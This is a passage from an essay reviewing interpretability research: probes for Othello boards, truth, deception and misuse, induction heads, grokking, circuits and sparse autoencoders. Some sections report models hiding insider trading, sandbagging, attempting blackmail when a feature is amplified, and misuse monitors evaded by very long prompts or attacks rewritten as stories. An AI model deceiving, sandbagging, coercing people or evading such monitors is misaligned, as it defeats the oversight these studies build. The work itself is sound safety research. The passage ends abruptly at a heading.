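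The edits were a much riskier test. Once the labels and directions were fixed, the hypothesis implied which moves the network should propose after each edit. Nobody had used those moves to train the probe, so the result is also novel in Worrall's sense. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the new labels and would be odd if the network tracked black and white.

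From about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, which did not fit their account. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them without the full board. Yet editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

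Later work has mostly strengthened the case. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the linear code even in a one-layer network, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found evidence of an internal board using a different method and seven families of models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated a baseline for how well one could guess the board from where the discs were placed, without working out which had changed colour. The linear probe for black and white scored below this baseline, while the one for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

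### Looking for truth without labels

An Othello board can be checked square by square. It is harder to find out what a language model takes to be true, particularly on questions that people can't answer, because there are no labels to train a probe on. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed to do without them. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe to give them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ that minimise

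(*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. On ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

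Truth satisfies these conditions, but so do many other properties. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that however the questions are divided into two groups, some probe satisfies the conditions perfectly. This probe labels the yes-statement true for one group and the no-statement true for the other. They then added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of each text, and the method often learned to tell the two words apart. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often learned to identify her opinion.

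Levinstein and Herrmann also showed that truth probes, including those trained with labels, could fail on sentences containing "not". Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that other researchers concluded from such failures that the probes may have found features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

The auxiliary hypothesis that consistency is enough to pick out truth therefore failed, and no formula that refers only to consistency can rescue it. Some other criterion has to distinguish what the model believes from what Alice believes. The hard core survives, since truth may still be a direction in the activations. But the most attractive promise of this work was to find that direction where people have no labels, and consistency alone can't do that.

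### Detecting deception

Researchers who want to detect lying in models have mostly gone back to training probes on labelled examples. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe received activations only from the statement, so it couldn't simply detect the word "deceptive" in the instruction.

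They tested it on scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The team still considered this inadequate as a robust defence.

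Results from smaller models are less encouraging. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three unfamiliar kinds of deception. It scored 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it hid the trading in a report, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new scenarios themselves scored from 0.869 to 0.950, so the model did contain the information needed to detect the deception. The original probe had learned a direction that worked for role-playing but carried over poorly to two of the three new scenarios.

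Yoo and Skapars also tried a repair. They split the activations into 100 main directions of variation and had a language model judge, from examples, which ones reflected deception in general and not just the details of the role-play. They then restricted a probe to the 19 best-rated directions. The test was fair because the judge had not seen the new scenarios, but the repair succeeded on only one of the two. The probe's score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the report but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

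A perfect probe score can also be a warning sign. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie probe that transferred between geography, science and history with an AUROC of 1.000. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the paper cautions that the probe may have recognised the template that produced the lies.

### Probes in deployed systems

Probes have had their clearest practical success in detecting misuse. A company can have a second language model read every conversation, but this is expensive. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

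*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An ordinary linear probe, which averages its score over all the tokens, missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average, so a 90-token request would make up about a ten-thousandth of the text and barely change the score. The team's chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3 per cent of the attacks, although the team had trained it only on short prompts.

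This repair was predicted to work on a kind of data that the probe had never seen, and it did. But the same probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when used as a monitor. The best arrangement, in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini, made fewer errors than either did alone. Google DeepMind has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

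*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that guards mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the system. In a separate comparison, the probe's outputs correlated less with those of text classifiers than the text classifiers' outputs did with each other. The probe evidently picked up something the text classifiers missed, so it did more than reduce the cost of running the system.

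The strongest result showing a probe outperforming a text monitor comes from the company Reflection AI. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the company's probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Both had thresholds set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations. The probe was trained on over a million passages labelled by the same kind of procedure as the test passages, which may account for some of its lead. The probe also cut the success rate of a set of recorded attacks from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, but the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to adapt to it.

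### Does a good detector show that the model represents what it detects?

Accurate detection shows that the activations contain the relevant information in a form the probe can use. That is a weak claim, because the text of a harmful request contains the information too. Changes that improve a probe's detection also tend to make it weaker evidence about the model. Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers and a memory of earlier tokens, so it can compute much of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang warned about this, but a company that only wants to block attacks has no reason to care. Anthropic's linear probe is better evidence of what the model itself computes, though without an intervention it can't show that Claude uses the property.

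As a research programme, probing has done better than saliency methods. Control tasks, description length and removal experiments each produced claims that could have turned out false, and the removal experiments did overturn some of probing researchers' earlier conclusions. In the Othello work, researchers made a risky prediction about a network's behaviour, and it came true. These successes support a more modest hard core than many early papers assumed: networks represent some properties as directions and use them, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show which properties those are.

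Whether a probe reads something the model uses matters little for detecting misuse, because people can read a conversation and check whether the probe was right. It matters more for deception, because researchers train their probes on lies that they told a model to produce, or that they staged, and hope that the probes will also detect lies nobody has noticed. That hope is much more reasonable if the probe reads something the model uses whenever it deceives. Bajwa and Poesio compared ways of finding directions for deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The direction that best detected deception was not the one that changed the model's behaviour most when they added it to the activations. For sycophancy, the ranking of the methods was reversed. A probe can evidently detect lies well without reading the direction that does most to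 make the model lie.

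## Has the study of circuits predicted anything before it was observed?

A circuit explains what causes a network's behaviour, so someone who has found one should be able to predict how the network will respond to a particular change in its parts, training or input. The edits to the Othello network came close to this, although they relied on probes. The best-known candidates from circuit research itself involve networks ranging from tiny ones that only add numbers to Anthropic's Claude models. In each case, it matters whether the prediction came before the result and whether someone who had never looked inside the network would have made the same prediction.

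### Fooling an image classifier with a pen

CLIP is a vision model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that single neurons in CLIP respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*. Dollar signs written across a photograph should therefore push CLIP towards the label "piggy bank", and they did, even when the photograph showed a dog. Handwritten words often led CLIP to the wrong label too.

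This would be a good novel prediction if the neurons had suggested the attack. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and proposed the attacks once the team discovered that it used text to classify images. The list doesn't record whether the neurons or CLIP's ordinary behaviour led to that discovery. Someone who knew only the behaviour could have predicted the attack in general, since a model that can read and has learned from captions is likely to classify an image by a label in it. The neuron supports a narrower prediction, that dollar signs in particular would make CLIP classify images as piggy banks.

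In later circuit work, *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the attacks to a small number of attention heads in CLIP's later layers and shows that disabling these heads protects the model without retraining. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a way to find such heads without labelled examples. Turning their attention away from the image improved results under attack by up to 46.9 per cent and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1 per cent. *Dyslexify* also warns that attackers could design images that draw more attention from these heads. That prediction depends on knowing the circuit and has not yet been tested.

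### Induction heads

Language models usually predict the five-hundredth token of a text better than the fiftieth, because they have more to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this difference to measure in-context learning:

in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about one and a half times the probability.

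In the same short period, the models formed induction heads, which the team had already found in two-layer networks. An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". It relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. At the second "cat", the induction head uses this record to find the token that followed the first "cat", and copies it.

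Olsson and her co-authors noticed that the two changes coincided and then proposed that one caused the other, so the coincidence itself was not a prediction. But they did derive one from their hypothesis. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, because it has no earlier layer for the helper, and it never learns much from context either. The team altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key, the numbers by which attention finds it, with the key of the token before:

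new key at position *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1

Training sets *s* to a value between 0 and 1. This makes the helper unnecessary. If induction heads cause the sudden rise, it should therefore occur in one-layer models and perhaps come earlier in deeper ones, and it did both.

The team had considered another explanation, that the rise comes when a model learns to combine its layers in general and that induction heads are only one result. Under that explanation there is no reason to expect an improvement in a single-layer model, so the experiment counts against it, at least for small models. The altered keys might still have helped some other mechanism that uses the previous token.

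Induction should also cause mistakes, and it did. During the sudden change, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

The paper's larger hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as well as small ones. Removing these heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. But the team ran no such experiments on its full-scale models, and called the evidence there correlational.

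*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the hypothesis against a rival in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had identified heads that carry a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and noted that some did not behave like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model ten worked examples of a task and a new question. Removing the function-vector heads did much more damage than removing the induction heads. When they spared the heads that ranked highly as both types, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads.

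On Olsson's measure, the ranking reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three more models. Olsson and colleagues had stated which kind of in-context learning they were measuring, so their hypothesis partly survives. But most people use the term for learning a task from examples, and other heads seem to account for most of that learning.

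Induction heads do still copy sequences in larger models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to recall a list in order. Removing 50 induction heads lowered the model's probability of moving to the next item from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

Newer theory also gives more precise predictions of when induction heads form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time induction heads take to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should roughly quadruple that time. Meehl would have preferred this to a prediction that something will happen suddenly, because the quadratic prediction could be wrong in many more ways.

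### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number *p*, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of all such sums for *p* = 113. The network soon got every training example right but almost all the other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it learned to answer those too. Alethea Power and colleagues had already discovered this delayed jump in accuracy, which they called grokking.

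Nanda's team worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two angles with the school formula

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* the score

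cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A cosine is at its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of *p*. For example, if *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, then *w* is 72 degrees. If the network adds 3 and 4, the sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

| Possible answer *c* | Angle, 72° × (7 − *c*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
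| 0 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 360° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 |

With *p* = 113, a single *k* gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. For *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

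Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. Either test could have contradicted the description of the finished network, so that description is well supported. It did not predict grokking, which was already known. The team also found that the circuit grows gradually, well before the network starts to answer unseen sums correctly. But Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures of progress from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Someone watching the network train for the first time would not have known what to measure.

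### Making a network forget how to add

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, made predictions about grokking in advance. They supposed that a network trained on addition can contain two kinds of circuit, one that memorises the training examples and one that adds. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, while an adding circuit does not. Memorising therefore needs smaller weights than adding when there are very few examples, but with enough examples it needs larger ones, and the network eventually switches to adding.

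There is therefore a critical number of examples at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and his co-authors predicted that a network that had learned to add would lose the ability if they kept training it on fewer examples than that. They called this ungrokking. They also predicted that accuracy would collapse sharply around the critical number, and that the final accuracy wouldn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. Their experiments confirmed all three predictions.

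Researchers already knew that networks can forget old skills when they learn new material, so someone might have expected some loss. But here the network saw no new material, only fewer of the old examples, and the earlier finding doesn't predict a sharp threshold. The team knew of no other explanation of grokking that had made such surprising predictions and had them confirmed.

A network near the critical number might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and get some unseen sums right. Varma's team acknowledged that their theory allowed this result but did not require it. They saw it clearly in at least 6 of 200 training runs.

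The theory also has an anomaly, since grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that something else in the training process has a similar effect. This repair could be tested independently, but they had not done so.

Ungrokking is probably the clearest novel prediction to come out of circuit research, and the earlier work on angles contributed to it. The team used the trigonometric description to pick out networks that relied almost entirely on the adding circuit, so they could check how that circuit's efficiency depended on the number of examples. However, the reasoning that led to ungrokking requires only that two circuits exist with different efficiencies, and doesn't use the details of the cosines.

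### Do different networks learn the same circuit?

Universality is the claim that different networks develop similar features and circuits. If it is true, researchers can apply what they learn from one network to others. Modular addition looks like an easy case for universality because every network is trained on the same task.

Yet Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that place numbers on a circle but never add the angles. These networks take the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line through 2 and 8, and so do the midpoints of 12 and 4 and of 7 and 9. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock. The network can therefore read the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. Zhong's team called this the Pizza algorithm, because it divides the inside of the circle into slices, and called the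 earlier one the Clock. The scores differ by one factor:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm, unlike one that uses the Clock, should therefore fail when the numbers differ by particular amounts. The team saw this pattern when it restricted networks to a single circle. The Pizza formula also accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in one network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

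The algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong's team varied attention continuously from fixed to normal, and found that networks with stronger attention more often learned the Clock, while those with wider layers more often learned the Pizza. Some networks seemed to mix the two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers the team trained arranged the numbers in circles.

This refutes the simplest version of universality, that the task alone determines the circuit. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had proposed another version, that networks use the same algorithm for modular addition and for combining permutations. It failed when Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different algorithm.

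*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) tries to rescue universality by describing the circuits more abstractly. It compares the circuits to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists. On their account, groups of neurons in both Clock and Pizza networks also narrow down the answer by using overlapping sets of numbers, though these sets don't have sharp boundaries.

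This rescue could easily have been ad hoc, because any two ways of adding are alike at a high enough level of abstraction. But it led to a new quantitative prediction, that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *p*. By the team's formula, four random frequencies are enough for *p* = 113 to give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by a tenth of its own score, and six are enough for *p* = 1,130. When the team counted the frequencies in networks trained with many values of *p*, a logarithmic curve fitted the counts very well. The counts could have come out differently, because training need not produce the number of frequencies that the formula shows to be sufficient.

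Language models that add ordinary numbers complicate the matter further. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports Quirke and Barez's finding that transformers add long numbers using a separate stream for each digit, with different algorithms for different positions. Claude uses another method, with a separate path for the last digit. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, a line wound into circles, and add them with a version of the Clock.

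Researchers keep finding circles and remainders in different networks, but the complete procedures differ. Even the similarity may be due more to decimal notation than to neural networks, since the last digit of a number is its remainder after division by ten. Universality is now a more modest claim. It still leads to predictions, but it no longer implies that a diagram of one network's algorithm will apply to another, which is what researchers most wanted. For example, someone who wants to edit a network that uses the Pizza algorithm can't rely on a diagram of the Clock.

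### Circuits that pass one test and fail another

The most studied circuit in a language model belongs to GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the heads responsible and measured how well they did the job without the rest of the network:

faithfulness = lead of the right name over the wrong one, circuit only / the same lead in the full model × 100

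They obtained 87 per cent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* with small and apparently reasonable changes, such as cutting individual connections instead of whole heads, or replacing activations with values from another sentence instead of an average. The results ranged from below zero to well over 100 per cent. A negative result means that the circuit scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

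The percentage even depended on whether the leads were averaged before or after dividing. If the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both, dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 80 per cent, while averaging the two sentences' percentages gives 125. The original 87 per cent was also an average of results that varied widely between sentences, and in many individual cases the circuit did not match the model.

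None of this proves that the circuit is wrong, because different ways of removing the rest of the network test different things. For example, setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with an average over similar sentences preserves it. Miller's team also tested very small transformers whose correct circuits they knew, and three automatic search methods found those circuits perfectly once the method of removal matched. But the seven earlier papers they compared had each used a different procedure. If researchers choose the procedure after seeing the results, a high score is hardly a successful prediction.

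Research on stored facts produced a more straightforward failure. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues scrambled a model's representation of a subject, such as the name of a landmark, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought back the right fact. Restoring the MLP activations in the middle layers had a strong effect. The team then changed weights in those layers and made the model give a new answer, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

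If a fact is stored in the layers where the tracing experiment finds it, edits should work best there. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that edits often worked just as well in other layers, and that the tracing results gave almost no help in choosing a layer. The successful edits had therefore not confirmed where the fact was stored. A network may pass a fact through many layers, and an edit to any of them can override it. The failed hypothesis was a natural one, and it mattered because researchers study circuits largely to learn where to intervene.

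Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests identify a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to check every possible circuit. One task was "exclusive or", where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly and several interpretations of the same circuit. Incompatible algorithms also passed intervention tests with perfect scores.

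These networks have only a few neurons, and a richer task might rule out more of the alternatives. But a larger network also contains many more possible circuits, too many for anyone to check. Two explanations that predict the same results may be equally good for some purposes, as Méloux and colleagues allow, but not for finding out which algorithm the network actually runs.

### Predictions about production models

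Varma's team could look for one effect by training 200 small networks. Nobody can train that many commercial language models, so most predictions about them concern what will happen when researchers change their activations.

Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic derived such predictions from attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To make a graph for one prompt, they replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from more interpretable features, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The graph shows these contributions as arrows. The "Texas" features in the Dallas example came from one of these graphs.

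"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse without planning ahead. Instead, its attribution graph showed features for "rabbit", a possible rhyme, active before the model began the line that would end with that word. When these features were suppressed, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The graph thus suggested a specific experiment that someone with only the finished poem would have had no reason to try.

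But the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts, and the paper reports that even the successful ones capture only a small part of what the model does. The published cases come from that quarter. They are evidence that some graphs support correct predictions, but they don't establish how often a new graph will. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time.

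In May 2026 Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner published a more systematic test in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short posts from Anthropic's interpretability team. Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most and the output words it directly promotes. Two features can match on both and still have different effects. For example, when a Claude model answered a question about the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active, but only one of them changed the answer to "red" when suppressed.

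Goel and her co-authors suspected that the difference lay in the later features each one connects to. They ranked these connections by strength, taking into account how often the features are active together. One "green" feature connected to features for naming colours. The other connected to features for web colour codes, so suppressing it should matter when someone asks for the code for green. They tried that question, and the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

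They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, of which only one in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the candidates from different kinds of information. The score was

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so that 0 is perfect and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
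|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and output words | 0.446 |
| Texts and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped, and the usual descriptions serve as a baseline of a kind that many interpretability papers lack. But in a group of five, 0.355 means that the correct feature ranked between second and third on average, and guessing would rank it third. The team had also chosen features that looked alike, which made the usual descriptions nearly useless from the start. They already knew that one feature in each group would work, which an engineer examining a new model would not know. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole collection as preliminary.

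The same method gave a more striking result in a blackmail test like the one staged for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it led the model to act on desperation rather than describe it. Strengthening that feature made the model attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. If the prediction came before the experiment, it is the kind alignment researchers would want, but with only a few features to choose from, the correct pick could also have been luck.

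## Were sparse autoencoders a progressive repair or an ad hoc one?

Researchers used a second network to extract the "rabbit" feature in Anthropic's experiment on rhyming verse, because it is not a single neuron. Many neurons in a language model respond to mixtures of inputs that nobody can summarize. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers proposed superposition to reconcile such neurons with the claim that networks have understandable parts, then built the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to recover those parts.

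### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. In 2020 it was little more than a suggestion. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks in which they could watch it happen. Each network squeezes a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to recover the original:

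*h* = W*x*

*x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Suppose there are three features and *h* has two numbers, so it is a point on a plane. Three directions on a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other, but they can be 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two, which measures their overlap, is then −0.5.

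If *b* is zero and only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, the network computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the network recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are on, each comes out as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true value. If all three are on, they cancel out and every output is zero.

The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the total squared error across the three features averages about 0.004. A network that stored two features without error and always output zero for the third would average 0.05. If each feature is on half the time, the three-feature arrangement averages 0.56 and the two-feature network 0.50, so dropping the third feature is better.

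Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between such arrangements. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important when all five were usually on. When each was off 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) develops a theory of the intermediate stage, in which some features overlap and others are still left out.

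For two features in one dimension, the team calculated which arrangement should have the lowest error, and the trained toy networks showed the same sharp change between arrangements. The evidence from real networks was weaker. If the toy models are right, rarer features should lead to more polysemantic neurons. This fits an image classifier whose later layers have more of these neurons and detect rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges, but the team already knew this about the classifier. They also suspected that the pentagons and other shapes were partly peculiar to the toy models.

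*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later made a riskier prediction. It used the same toy model to derive how a language model's loss should depend on its width, the number of dimensions in its activations. If superposition is strong, loss should fall roughly in inverse proportion to width for a broad range of feature frequencies. Openly available language models roughly follow this rule. Researchers already knew that loss falls smoothly as models grow, but nobody had tuned the toy model to produce that rate, so the result is novel in Worrall's sense. But other theories of scaling also predict smooth curves, so this is only moderate support for superposition.

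### How a sparse autoencoder works

If networks do store features in overlapping directions, it should be possible to find those directions. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder decides how strongly each entry *i* is active for a given activation *x*, and its decoder adds up the entries' directions *d*ᵢ:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

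reconstruction = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Training adjusts the weights *w*, the directions *d* (here all of length 1) and the constants *b* and *c*. The last term is a sparsity penalty, which the SAE needs because different strengths can produce the same activation. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees sum to zero, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce exactly the same activation as 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The penalty is λ for the first set and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first, in which only the feature that was really on has a nonzero strength.

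Researchers have since developed several variants. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest entries for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

### What the first dictionaries found

Bricken's team at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 entries. One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the entry was active. No neuron came close to matching it. When the researchers fixed the entry at a high value, the model's output changed accordingly. The SAE had learned only from activations, with no information about their effect on the output, so this change was also novel in Worrall's sense.

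One entry in a dictionary of 512 responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The larger dictionary had three such entries. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found, to their surprise, that they contained readable text, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

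One team member rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, and found the features far easier to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reported similar success from a parallel project.

Bricken and colleagues also reported a failure that bears on superposition itself. They had hoped to train models without superposition, in which each neuron would have one meaning. They went as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token, shows why:

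neuron on for A only: loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

neuron on for A and B: loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The mixed neuron predicts better, because it always narrows four possibilities to two. Polysemantic neurons can therefore arise without superposition, and their existence is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seemed in 2020. (In late 2026 critics went further and questioned whether superposition was the right explanation at all.)

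*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the team raised that entry's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The method had not been designed to produce the response to photographs, and the result could easily have been different.

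The same project showed that the dictionaries were far from complete. About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest one were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found entries for only about 60 per cent of them. Elhage and colleagues had wanted to list *all* of a model's features so that someone could show that the model has no means of doing a certain kind of harm, but a list with unknown gaps can't support that claim.

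### Are the entries the network's own features?

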